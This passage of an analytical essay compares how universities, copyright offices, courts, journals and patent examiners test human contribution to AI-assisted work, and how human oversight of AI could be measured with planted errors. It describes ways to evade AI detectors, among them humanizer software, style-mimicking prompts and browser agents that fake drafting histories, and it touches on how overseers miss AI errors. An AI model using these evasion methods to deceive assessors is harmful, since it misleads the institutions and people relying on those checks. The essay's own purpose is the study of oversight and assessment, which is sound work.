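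The parents' two detector scores were no better as evidence than Turnitin's, and the three together mostly show that detectors can disagree. But a university that relies on one detector has little reason to refuse to consider two others. Marber's ruling mentions no drafts or revision history from either side, so there was little other evidence besides the professor's impression of the writing.

Such impressions are weak evidence. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely each of 100 essays was to be AI-written. GPTZero had classified half of the essays as AI-written. The officers' ratings had an AUC of 0.70, which means that if one essay is drawn at random from each half, the one GPTZero classified as AI-written gets the higher rating about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

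### Why a detector score is poor proof

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is, because language models tend to choose likely words. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* explains that people writing carefully in a second language often use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns, which can make their writing look machine-made. In a 2023 test, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and all seven flagged the same 18. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that these figures may not apply to current systems.

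The leading commercial detectors are now much better. The research group Epoch AI tested three of them in versions available in June 2026. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two on abstracts of academic papers. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native speakers. The figures below are for writing old enough that it was almost certainly done without AI.

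| Study | Human writing | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 495 passages of blogs, fiction and science | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0%, Originality.ai 4% |
| Isley and colleagues | Essays by applicants before ChatGPT | Pangram 0.3% and GPTZero 0.8% of applicants |
| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts from 2013–15 | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0% |
| Park and colleagues | Manuscripts from 2018–22 | From 0% to 100%, depending on the detector |

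Isley and colleagues also found no sign that GPTZero made more errors on international applicants, so the bias found in 2023 is not inevitable. But this finding is based only on high-confidence verdicts of "AI written". Error rates were considerably higher when they also included texts that GPTZero labelled as mixed.

The range in the last row shows how much the results depend on the detector. Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version that a professional human editor had polished. Editing reduced one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. A student whose tutor corrects their English could therefore be more or less likely to be falsely flagged, depending on which detector the university uses.

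Even a low error rate leads to many false accusations when a university checks thousands of papers. According to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), Turnitin reports a false-positive rate below 1% per document. Do writes that Vanderbilt University applied a 1% rate to the 75,000 papers it had checked in a year, estimated that the detector would wrongly flag about 750, and switched it off.

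The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many students cheat. Do cites a survey in which the proportion of British undergraduates who put AI text straight into their work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. Suppose the same proportions apply to essays, and a detector catches 80% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Out of 1,000 essays at the 2024 rate, it would flag 24 AI essays and about 10 human ones, so nearly three in ten flags would be wrong. At the 2026 rate, it would flag 96 AI essays and about 9 human ones, so roughly one flag in twelve would be wrong. A flag is therefore a good reason to look more closely at an essay, but not to punish the student without further evidence.

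Even when a detector correctly flags AI text, the flag does not show who supplied the ideas. Amin and colleagues showed that a finished text can never establish this. Karr and colleagues had a language model improve the prose of 642 real abstracts, and detectors flagged 38% to 80% of the polished versions, depending on the detector and the age of the abstract. After the researchers ran AI rewrites through a "humanizer", software designed to evade detection, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%. The prompt asked for more than grammar corrections, and abstracts are not student essays. Still, the results suggest that an honest student who polishes an essay with AI could face a higher risk of being flagged than a dishonest one who uses a humanizer.

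Students may not need special software to evade AI detectors. In Epoch AI's test, the detectors caught nearly all the AI text that came from a basic prompt. When the researchers gave the models five passages by an author and asked for the same style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results. A student could do this with their own old essays.

A detector score is much harder to check than a citation, because neither the student nor the university can look up whether a score of 98% is right.

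### What drafting records prove

Hingham's English department told students to write all their work in assigned Google documents and not to paste in blocks of text from elsewhere. A browser extension could then capture how each document developed. Records like this show when text entered the document, whether someone typed or pasted it, and what they later changed.

A document's edit history does not show where the words came from. A student can retype an AI essay from a phone, which produces hours of typing and no pasted blocks. Adding a few mistakes and correcting them later would make the history more convincing. An AI agent that can control a browser could write the notes, outline and essay itself, typing in bursts over several evenings and replacing a weak paragraph the next day. The file alone might not reveal that the student was absent.

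Drafting records are therefore better at catching careless students than determined ones. They can also count against honest students who write by hand, dictate, or draft in another program. Pasted text is much stronger evidence when the student knew in advance that they had to write in the document. Time is a particularly weak measure because students who know that a teacher checks it can leave the document open without working. RNH's 52 minutes looked suspicious next to the other students' seven hours because those students had not been told to increase their time.

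A revision history is more useful as a source of questions. Karr and colleagues, like Do, recommend considering drafts together with the student's explanation of the work. A tutor could ask why the second section moved to the end, or why a source disappeared between drafts. Students forget some of their reasons, but someone who made the changes should be able to explain several of them. A student whose agent made the changes would have to study the record first, and might learn a fair amount about the essay by doing so.

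### From policing to assessment design

Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, has published non-binding guidance that moves away from trying to catch students who use AI. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), which TEQSA commissioned, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues write that detecting AI use with certainty is "all but impossible". They give universities three options for any assessment: allow AI within set limits, design a task in which AI use makes no difference to what the student demonstrates, or supervise the student directly.

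Many teachers have tried to set limits on AI use with a scale. The best known is the AI Assessment Scale, whose revised version has five levels: no AI, AI for planning, AI as a collaborator, full use of AI, and exploration of new uses. A teacher picks a level for each task so that students know, for instance, that they may brainstorm with a chatbot but not have it draft paragraphs.

Such a scale helps students who want to follow the rules. Petrie's instructions amounted to a scale with one permitted use, and RNH later said he had been confused about them. But a scale does not ensure that students comply. Lodge and colleagues warn that if a university allows any AI use, in most cases it effectively allows students to use AI for the entire task. A student working at home can easily go from asking AI for ideas to asking it for the essay, and the marker sees only the essay. The "no AI" level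 has the same problem, as the admissions essays show.

The University of Sydney divides assessments into two lanes to avoid making rules it cannot enforce. Open assessments, such as essays and projects done at home, are mainly meant to help students learn, and students may use AI for them. Secure assessments establish what a student can do. They take place in person under supervision, and the examiner may allow AI but must be able to control its use.

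The next decision is how many secure assessments a degree needs. Lodge and colleagues describe three approaches:

- **Across the degree:** The university places a few secure assessments at important points. This needs fewer of them, but departments have to coordinate, and it works poorly when students can choose almost any combination of subjects.
- **In every subject:** Students must pass at least one secure task to pass each subject. Universities can introduce this quickly, but it creates a lot of work and relies on dozens of separate tasks all being secure.
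- **A mixture:** Some groups of subjects share secure assessments and others keep their own. This suits large, complicated degrees but is harder to explain to students.

Sydney favours the first, partly because of cost. But if a degree has only a few secure assessments, each matters more to the student, so any unfairness in them is more serious.

### Testing the person instead of the product

One of Sydney's secure formats applies the understanding test almost directly. A student prepares a presentation at home using AI, then answers questions about it in person. The university can assess the answers, so it does not have to establish who wrote which slide.

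A university can ask a student to do similar work again, because it is assessing an ability that the student should still have. Few other institutions have this option. The Copyright Office could not have settled Jason Allen's claim by asking him to make another picture, since the claim depended on how he had made the first one.

Oral examination is the obvious way to check that students did their own work, and it is coming back. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reports that deans are experimenting with different assessment methods because they worry about students' "cognitive surrender" to AI. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Denmark has introduced oral defences of written work in upper secondary schools, where students have to explain the content, argument, method and conclusions of what they submit.

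Storey (2026), in *When AI writes the doctoral thesis*, argues that examiners should ask exploratory questions, which require candidates to reason, instead of confirmatory ones, which candidates can answer by reciting the text. A candidate can answer "What did you conclude in chapter three?" from memory, but "Would you still conclude that if half your interviewees had been lying?" is much harder to prepare for, even with an AI system to practise with.

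An oral examination does not prove authorship, because a student could study an AI essay for a week and explain it well. A student who wrote their own essay may also explain it badly two months later. The student who studied the AI essay has arguably learned the subject and should pass if the course is meant to teach it. If the course is meant to teach writing, that student should also write something under supervision.

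Universities should therefore keep the grade separate from any accusation. A poor oral performance is a fair reason for a low mark if the university has told students that the oral counts, but it is weak evidence that someone cheated in November. If Newby's essay had come with a short conversation about its argument, the professor could have marked what Newby knew without first deciding whether to trust Turnitin's result. The university would have needed to rule on misconduct only if it wanted to punish him.

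### Cost, anxiety, disability and fairness

Oral checks take a lot of staff time. Sydney received more than 2.2 million assessment submissions in 2024, and a ten-minute conversation about each would take about 367,000 hours, or more than 200 people working full time for a year. No university will do that, but it could audit a sample, as a reader of Do's article suggested. Checking a random 1% of Sydney's submissions would take about 3,700 hours. With an average of 4.4 assessments per subject, a student who takes eight subjects a year would have roughly a 30% chance of being checked at least once. That might deter quite a lot of students, although it would not show what the other 70% had learned.

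Many students also find speaking to an examiner frightening, and a nervous student may know far more than they manage to say. Universities can reduce this problem by giving students ungraded practice and not letting one conversation decide a whole degree. Under the present system, students are already anxious about being wrongly accused of using AI, according to the survey Do cites.

A more serious objection concerns disability. Hurst (2026) argues in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* that students who stammer will lose marks if examiners reward fluency instead of understanding. Newby, who attributed the style of his essay partly to his disabilities, might also have found an unexpected interview harder than most students would. The best reply is that the understanding test requires students to work unaided but doesn't require them to speak. A student could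 type the answers in a supervised room, with extra time, and the examiner could still ask follow-up questions. Students should be able to get this arrangement without first failing an oral.

Fluent students may also do better than they deserve. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, warn that universities risk rewarding "the gift of the gab" rather than developing it. A course should teach speaking if it means to assess it, and otherwise leave delivery out of the marking criteria. A marker can grade a written exam without knowing whose it is, which isn't possible in an oral. Recording the conversation and having a second examiner mark it would help to catch bias, but would add to the cost.

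Others object to supervised assessment altogether. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'* (2026), a provost argues that going back to analogue exams would test students' skills poorly. This is a strong objection to three-hour handwritten exams, especially in degrees whose graduates will use AI every day. It is weaker against Sydney's approach, in which an examiner can give students an AI system and watch how they use it.

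Supervision is also getting harder. Sydney's framework says examiners must be able to restrict smart glasses, rings and earpieces as well as phones and laptops, and acknowledges that this is costly and intrusive. Times Higher Education's *'Checkmate' looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) quotes an expert who calls a New Zealand case "the tip of the iceberg" and warns that banning the technology will not solve the problem. An oral examiner can change the subject quickly and listen for a delay while the student waits for an answer to appear. But students who stammer or think in a second language also pause, so an examiner who treats hesitation as a sign of cheating could accuse some of the same people the 2023 detectors flagged.

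## The tests compared on one piece of work

The cases so far differ in both their facts and the tests used, so it is hard to tell which produced a given result. Applying all six tests to the same piece of work avoids this problem. The table shows what each test requires and how it works in practice.

| Test | Human act that counts | Usual evidence | Who must prove it | When someone checks | What failure costs |
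|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (US Copyright Office) | Determining the expressive details of the output | The applicant's description, plus prompts and images if the examiner asks | The applicant | On application, and again if the owner sues | No registration for the AI-generated material |
| Selection and arrangement (US Copyright Office) | Creatively choosing, combining or modifying AI-generated parts | The finished work, sometimes with a video or layered file | The applicant | On application, and again if the owner sues | No registration for the arrangement or changes |
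| Intellectual investment (some Chinese courts) | Making personal choices in designing, prompting and adjusting | Original prompts, settings, drafts and records of changes | The claimant | During a lawsuit over copying | The claimant loses, and others can keep using the work |
| Accountability (journals) | Agreeing to answer for the whole work and, under the ICMJE's criteria, contributing to it | The authors' own statements | The authors, whose word editors usually accept | At submission, then only if someone complains | Loss of authorship, a misconduct finding or a submission ban |
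| Verification (courts) | Checking the output against reality before relying on it | The citations, and the filer's account of the checks | The filer vouches by signing, but an opponent or judge usually has to find the error | After filing | Anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case |
| Understanding (universities) | Explaining or reproducing the work unaided | Supervised work or an oral examination | The student for the mark, the university for an accusation of cheating | During assessment | A lower mark, or a penalty if the university establishes misconduct |

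### A consultant's report

Suppose a consultant gives an AI agent a 300-word brief for a 20-page report on how a group of hospitals could use less energy. She rejects the agent's first two outlines, accepts the third and picks one of five drafts. She rewrites the two-page conclusion in her own words, checks 40 of the 60 citations and signs the report. She cannot explain its statistical method, which the agent chose. The agent's log contains the brief, the outlines and all five drafts.

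This comparison assumes that the same report goes to a copyright office, a Chinese court, a journal, an American judge and a university examiner, although no real report would go to all five.

She passes the control test only for the conclusion. At 500 words a page, the report is more than thirty times as long as the brief, and the agent chose nearly all the words in the first 18 pages. National Law Review's *USCO Releases Part 2 of its Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a person who writes prompts to an editor who gives a novelist high-level suggestions and does not become an author of the novel by doing so. Rejecting two outlines would not help her, because the Copyright Office does not count repeated attempts as control.

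She could register the conclusion and disclaim the rest. She would own the copyright in the conclusion even if she never applied to register it, because registration is not a condition of copyright, as the U.S. Copyright Office points out in its court filing against Allen. If the agent had copied sentences from her brief into the report, she could claim those too.

She gains little more under the selection-and-arrangement test, because she took one draft whole. If she had used the background section from one draft and the cost analysis from another, and ordered the sections herself, she might have owned the arrangement. Her new conclusion counts as a modification. The Copyright Alliance notes that a modification needs only minimal creativity, but the copyright would not cover the pages she left unchanged.

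A Chinese court might grant the consultant copyright in the whole report, since Li won after four runs and no retouching by hand. This is partly a guess, because the best-known rulings under the intellectual-investment test concern pictures. According to China IP Law Update, the Beijing court expects claimants to explain their creative thinking, their input commands, and how they selected and modified the output. The consultant's log covers all of this except her thinking. Without the log, she would be in much the same position as Zhou, who lost after trying to reconstruct the process. Her claim would also be weaker if her brief contained little besides a topic and a page limit, because it would then show few choices of her own. If she won, she would probably have to label the report, because CMS's *China* reports that the court in Li's case held that copyright owners should clearly indicate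 which AI technology or model they used.

Journals would disagree about whether she qualifies as an author. She passes arXiv's version of the accountability test by signing, as long as she reports the AI use. Under the ICMJE's criteria, her case is borderline. Interpreting data counts as a contribution, and she wrote the conclusion, but it is hard to interpret the results of a method one cannot explain. Doctors sign papers whose statistics they could not reproduce, but those papers often have a statistician among the authors, and hers does not. In her favour, the ICMJE requires authors to make sure that someone investigates any questions about accuracy, which she could do by hiring a statistician.

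Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, she is still responsible for the 20 citations she did not check, so an invented source among them would be her fault. Some journals would object to all 60 citations. The medical journal *JAMA* now forbids authors to generate references with AI, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). If the agent supplied the references, she would break that rule even if she had checked every one and found no mistakes.

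She fails the verification test because she didn't check those 20 citations, a third of the list. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 1.23% of the citations from one version of ChatGPT were fake, and 6.57% of those from another. If errors occur independently, 20 citations would include at least one fake about 22% of the time at the lower rate and 74% of the time at the higher one. Today's models probably produce fewer fakes than either version. If all 20 were accurate, she would comply with Florida's new clause even though she hadn't checked them, but she would still have skipped part of the reasonable inquiry that Rule 11 requires.

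She also fails the understanding test, at least for the statistics. An examiner could still give her marks for the conclusion if she can defend it. Her poor answer about the method would not show that she had cheated, especially if the course allowed AI.

### Changing one fact at a time

The next table shows what happens if she checks all the citations and finds them accurate, if she can explain the method, or if she leaves the conclusion as the agent wrote it. Each column changes only one fact.

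| Test | Original facts | All 60 citations checked | Method explained | Conclusion left as generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Passes for the conclusion only | No change | No change | Fails |
| Selection and arrangement | Passes for the rewritten conclusion only | No change | No change | Fails |
| Intellectual investment | Probably passes | No change | No change | Less certain |
| Accountability | Passes at arXiv, doubtful under the ICMJE | No change | Probably passes both | Passes at arXiv, probably fails under the ICMJE |
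| Verification | Fails | Passes for the citations | No change | No change |
| Understanding | Fails on the method | No change | Passes | No change |

Checking the other 20 citations might take an afternoon and would change only one verdict. The checking gives her no more copyright, because she has not changed a word. A judge could still ask what evidence supports the report's statistical claims, since Rule 11 covers facts as well as law.

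If she understood the method before she rewrote the conclusion, she was interpreting the results, and her claim to authorship under the ICMJE is much stronger. If she learned it a month later to prepare for a university's oral examination, she passes, because the examination tests what she can do now. But her contribution to the paper is the same as before, and the ICMJE's first criterion concerns that contribution.

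Leaving the conclusion as generated affects the most verdicts. In the United States, she could register only any sentences that survived from her brief. A Chinese court could still find personal choices in the brief and in her reasons for rejecting the outlines. Under the ICMJE's criteria, she would have drafted and interpreted nothing, so she would have to rely on having set the question and reviewed the draft critically. Her review looks thin, given the citations and the statistics. arXiv would still accept her signature.

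### Responsible without being an author

The verdicts differ because the institutions protect different things. If the consultant left the conclusion as generated, she might hold no copyright in the report in the United States, yet an American court could still fine her for an invented case on page 12. An invented case misleads a judge no matter who wrote the sentence citing it, whereas copyright exists to reward people for what they create, and she did not write that sentence.

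The reverse can also happen. Suppose she had written all 20 pages herself, from memory, without looking up any sources. She would have copyright in the text, including its mistakes, because the Copyright Office does not assess a work's artistic merit or intrinsic quality. But she would be in serious trouble if she filed it in court.

Exchanging copyright's control test and the courts' checking test would give absurd results. A proofreader would own the copyright in a novel if checking the text were enough. Under the control test, a lawyer could escape blame for citing a fake case by showing that ChatGPT had chosen the words.

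Journals have the most trouble with people like the consultant because the ICMJE uses authorship for both credit and accountability. She can easily take responsibility for the report, but her claim to credit is weaker. Her byline could also mislead clients. A hospital group that sees her name on the cover may assume that she can sell it the copyright in the whole report, when in the United States she may own the copyright in only two pages.

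### Patents and the person who conceived the invention

The American patent law test comes closest to requiring both contribution and understanding. Suppose page 14 of the report describes a new water pump. The brief asked only for ways to save energy, and the agent came up with the pump. The consultant wants to patent it.

She cannot name the agent as the inventor. Stephen Thaler, who tried to register the Creativity Machine's picture, also applied for patents that listed another AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In 2022 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, held that only a human can be an inventor. It did not decide whether people could patent inventions made with AI's help.

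The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) addressed that question in February 2024. Under USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), a person who used AI had to make a "significant contribution" to the invention. The Office took this standard from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about when several people are joint inventors. Each person must:

1. contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or, in some cases, to making it work;
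2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention; and
3. do more than explain well-known ideas or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

The Office reasoned that someone working alone with an AI system should have to meet the same conditions. It wanted patents to reward human ingenuity, and worried that patenting inventions made without human ingenuity would restrict access to those inventions and hinder later human innovation. An executive order from President Biden had also required the Office to publish guidance.

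The consultant would probably have failed. The Office said that a person who only presents a problem to an AI system may not be an inventor, and that recognising the output as an invention is not necessarily enough. Owning or overseeing the system does not qualify someone by itself. The consultant might have passed if she had written her prompt to draw out a particular solution, or significantly improved the agent's design. In some situations, a person who trained the system for that specific problem could also be an inventor.

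The Office applied the standard separately to each claim, a numbered statement of what a patent covers. If the consultant had designed only the pump's valve, she might have kept a claim to the valve but had to amend or cancel the others.

In November 2025, the Office withdrew all of this. The Office said in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) that the *Pannu* conditions apply only when several people may be joint inventors. An AI system is not a person, so someone who works alone with one has no possible co-inventor. When two or more people invent something with AI, the conditions still apply among them. According to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025), the Office also said the change implemented a January 2025 executive order directing agencies to promote American leadership in AI by revising the previous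 administration's policies.

Examiners now ask the ordinary question of who conceived the invention. Conception means forming in one's mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention." A general goal or research plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research or experimentation. The analysis depends on whether the inventor can describe the invention in specific detail.

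Rich and Borella (2025) argue on a patent law blog that the change reflects a new administration, not new law, since both versions rely on the same court decisions. They compare it to a "point of emphasis" in sport, where the rules stay the same but officials focus on different things. They think the Office is encouraging examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

It is less clear whether the new question is easier for the consultant. She had no pump in mind when she wrote the brief, but after reading page 14 she might be able to describe every part of it. The Office does not directly address whether a person can conceive an invention by reading about it in an AI system's output. It does say that AI systems may "generate ideas" and still be tools, like laboratory equipment. It also cites an 1853 Supreme Court decision that Samuel Morse did not lose his rights to the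 telegraph by getting information from books and experts.

But Morse used what he learned to make his own invention, whereas the consultant would be reading about a finished one. The Office also requires the inventor of a patented plant both to have contributed to creating it and to have recognized that it was unique, and it applies this rule to plants developed with AI. Under these rules, the consultant probably did not conceive the pump, however well she understands it. If so, she could pass a university's oral examination on the pump and still not be its inventor.

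The Office might never find out, because it presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, although each normally has to sign an oath or declaration that they believe this. The 2024 guidance reminded applicants that they must disclose evidence that an AI system had made a named inventor's supposed contribution. It also reminded people who file patent papers that they must make the same reasonable inquiry that Rule 11 requires, which it suggested could include asking whether and how an inventor used AI. The Office has withdrawn the reminders, but the duties come from separate regulations.

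### Effort, records and the burden of proof

Hard work alone rarely counts for much under these rules. Allen got no credit for 624 rounds of prompting, and the Munich court gave none for time or care. In patent law, building and testing a device that someone else conceived does not make a person its inventor, however long the work takes.

Effort counts most clearly under Rule 11, because a reasonable inquiry partly depends on it. Patent law also makes an exception for unpredictable fields such as chemistry, where someone may be unable to conceive a compound fully until an experiment succeeds. The 2024 guidance therefore accepted that a successful experiment on an AI system's output could sometimes show a significant contribution. The Chinese courts consider effort too, but they look for intellectual choices, so time spent only pressing a button would presumably not help.

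Records made during the work usually persuade institutions more than later accounts do. Keirsey's video helped persuade the Copyright Office, while Zhou's reconstruction failed in Beijing. Under a similar rule in patent law, an inventor who cannot describe the invention in specific detail cannot objectively prove later that they had a complete picture of it. Li's case is a partial exception, because his video was also a re-creation. Universities often have good reason to give later accounts more weight, because an examiner can learn more from ten minutes of conversation with a student than from a perfect edit history.

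The burden of proof usually falls on whoever claims the work. Allen had to show the Copyright Office that he was the author, and the claimants in Beijing and Munich had to show their creative choices. The burden tends to shift when an institution wants to punish someone. Adelphi University lost its case partly because it had treated Newby as responsible without properly considering his evidence. A copyright certificate also shifts the burden to whoever disputes the copyright.

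Patents are a more surprising exception, since an inventor asks for exclusive rights, as Allen did, but gets the benefit of the doubt from the start. The difference is smaller in practice because the Copyright Office also takes most applicants at their word.

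## Whether the tests could measure human oversight

European law requires people to oversee AI systems in some cases. It sets no scale for how well they do it, so a measure based on one of the authorship tests could be useful.

### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that their overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that the Act is vague about how much overseers must understand. The requirement also concerns the system's design, and a well-designed system can still have an inattentive overseer.

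Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply to uses such as hiring and policing from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. The other main group is AI in products that already have their own safety laws, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives its new date as August 2028.

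The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts significant decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". Ropes & Gray explains that even when a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the decision. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

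A company can avoid these restrictions by putting a human in the process, so it matters what that human does. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes guidance from European and British regulators that reviewers should weigh the algorithm's recommendation alongside all the other available information. If reviewers agree with the algorithm too often, the regulators may treat the decisions as solely automated.

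Uber relied on human review to defend dismissing drivers whom its software had flagged. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, so the decisions counted as solely automated. A lower court had sided with Uber on this point. The appeal court also rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound, an EU agency. That October, a court ruled that Uber had not complied, and the drivers' union ADCU puts the resulting penalties at €584,000.

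The Uber ruling shows that a court can recognise a review with almost no substance. It is less helpful for judging a reviewer who spends two minutes on each file and agrees with the software 98% of the time, since that reviewer could be rubber-stamping or working carefully.

### Whether people can do the job

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and doubts that most overseers can do what the policies expect of them. The strictest policies call for "meaningful" oversight. None of them defines it, but they generally expect overseers to be free to override the algorithm, to understand how it works, and to consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its advice.

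Green argues that human oversight of algorithms does not reliably protect people. Many American judges can override software that estimates a defendant's risk, but they often do so to detain people it recommended releasing. Explaining an algorithm's advice can make people trust it more, even when it is wrong. People still rely too heavily on algorithms after training or explicit instructions to check the results. London police who were supposed to verify facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were.

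Green also thinks that requiring oversight can do harm, because it reassures the public about algorithms that agencies should not be using and shifts blame from the officials who chose the software to frontline staff with little power over it. He would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before using the algorithm.

Green also cites some contrary evidence, a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. Much of his evidence concerns predictions of things an overseer cannot look up, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A citation or a diagnosis should be easier to check, because the overseer often has the information needed to catch the mistake.

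People still miss many of those mistakes. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the advice unchanged, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

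Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning accuracy, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group's average includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap on the cases with flawed advice would be about 23 points.

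The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model now. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the trial measured how doctors responded to mistakes the researchers had planted, and it is not obvious that a better model would change those responses.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work. An agency therefore has to check whether people catch errors, even if they are qualified, trained and told to do so.

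### The control test as a share of information

The score by Xie and colleagues from the opening section is the closest thing to a numerical version of the copyright control test. It estimates how much of an output's information comes from the prompt. With base-2 logarithms, information is measured in bits, and an output that carries 2,000 bits is as improbable as 2,000 heads in a row from a fair coin. If an agent's report carries 2,000 bits without the prompt and 1,400 with it, the prompt accounts for 600 of the 2,000 bits, so the human share is 30%.

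In some ways the human share behaves as a measure of control should. It fell when Xie and colleagues had a model write longer texts from the same titles, because the model was supplying more of the content. It also fell when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. Asking for a different writing style made little difference.

Measuring human contribution in bits works badly for choices among finished outputs. Jason Allen ran 624 rounds of prompts and got four images each time, or 2,496 in all. If each image were equally likely to be chosen, picking one would add log₂ 2,496, or about 11.3 bits. Even if an image carried only 2,000 bits, those 11.3 bits would be less than 0.6% of the total. The Copyright Office would not object, since it gives no credit for picking an output, but an overseer's job consists largely of such choices.

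A decision to approve or reject carries at most one bit of information on average, and less if the answer is nearly always yes. If an overseer stops an agent from deleting a hospital's patient records, that may be the most important thing anyone does there all year, but it would barely affect the score. It may not count at all, because rejecting an output leaves nothing to score. An overseer who has the agent copy ten pages of pointless instructions into its report, however, would get a very high score.

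The score could be changed to give more weight to decisions that prevent more harm, but the assessor would then have to estimate what would have happened without the overseer. That estimate is most of the original problem, and measuring bits would add little to it. Xie and colleagues say the score covers only the information in a person's input, and they do not claim that it measures judgement. They warn that it misses the selecting and editing of AI output, which may be a significant creative contribution.

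Apart from the criticism by Amin and colleagues, no work seems to have followed up the score directly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, presenting tests for employers who want to know how well a candidate works with AI. The tests grade the finished work without trying to establish who wrote which part, then measure the candidate separately, for instance by how well they find errors and whether they can answer questions about what they submitted. These measures resemble the tests that courts and universities use.

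### The verification test with planted errors

An assessor can score the verification test by putting known errors into AI output, giving the output to the reviewer in the normal way, and counting how many errors the reviewer finds. A reviewer who catches 13 out of 20 scores 65%.

With only 20 errors, luck strongly affects the result. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 43% to 82% for the reviewer's catch rate. That range is narrow enough to distinguish the reviewer from someone who catches almost nothing, but not from a colleague who catches 75%. If the reviewer caught 65 out of 100 errors, the interval would shrink to about 55% to 74%.

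The assessor also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Peh and colleagues use d′ (d-prime), a measure from signal detection theory. It converts the share of errors caught and the share of correct statements wrongly flagged into positions on a normal curve, then subtracts the second position from the first.

If a document has 20 false statements and 80 true ones, a reviewer who flags 13 of the false statements and 8 of the true ones has a d′ of about 1.7. Another reviewer flags 13 of the false statements and 52 of the true ones. Both catch 65% of the errors, but the second also flags 65% of the true statements, so their d′ is zero, no better than flagging statements at random.

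For years, researchers have used planted errors to measure reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A hospital that judged oversight only by qualifications would have greatly overestimated it.

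A reviewer can also hand the checking to another AI. If that AI catches the errors, the document's recipient may not care who found them, but the score is then weak evidence of the person's own skill. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the best lazy strategy the "AI floor". In their model, a person who has the skill passes and a person who lacks it relies on the AI, so the chance of passing is c + (1 − c)F, where c is the floor and F is the chance that the person has the skill.

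Suppose an AI checker working alone would find 40% of the planted errors. A reviewer who found 65% would then have an F of (0.65 − 0.40)/0.60, or about 42%. A high floor also makes the test less informative. With a floor of 50%, an assessor needs about three times as many planted errors to get the same precision.

An assessor can estimate the floor in advance by running the lazy strategy many times. Peh and colleagues calculate that it takes 29 straight failures to show, with 95% confidence, that the floor is below 10%. They warn that a new model can change the floor, so the assessor has to repeat the runs after each update. It seems possible to keep the floor low, since in their grading tests only one of 155 plain copiers, who sent the AI's answer unchanged, reached the passing standard.

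Rare errors are a harder problem. A radiologist who sees 12 wrong suggestions in 40 has reason to become suspicious, while an overseer whose system fails once in 5,000 decisions has almost none. Planting errors at a realistic rate would mean waiting months for a usable score, but planting them more often would probably make the overseer look more alert than they normally are. An organisation could benefit from this effect by planting errors permanently, so that its overseers always have something to find.

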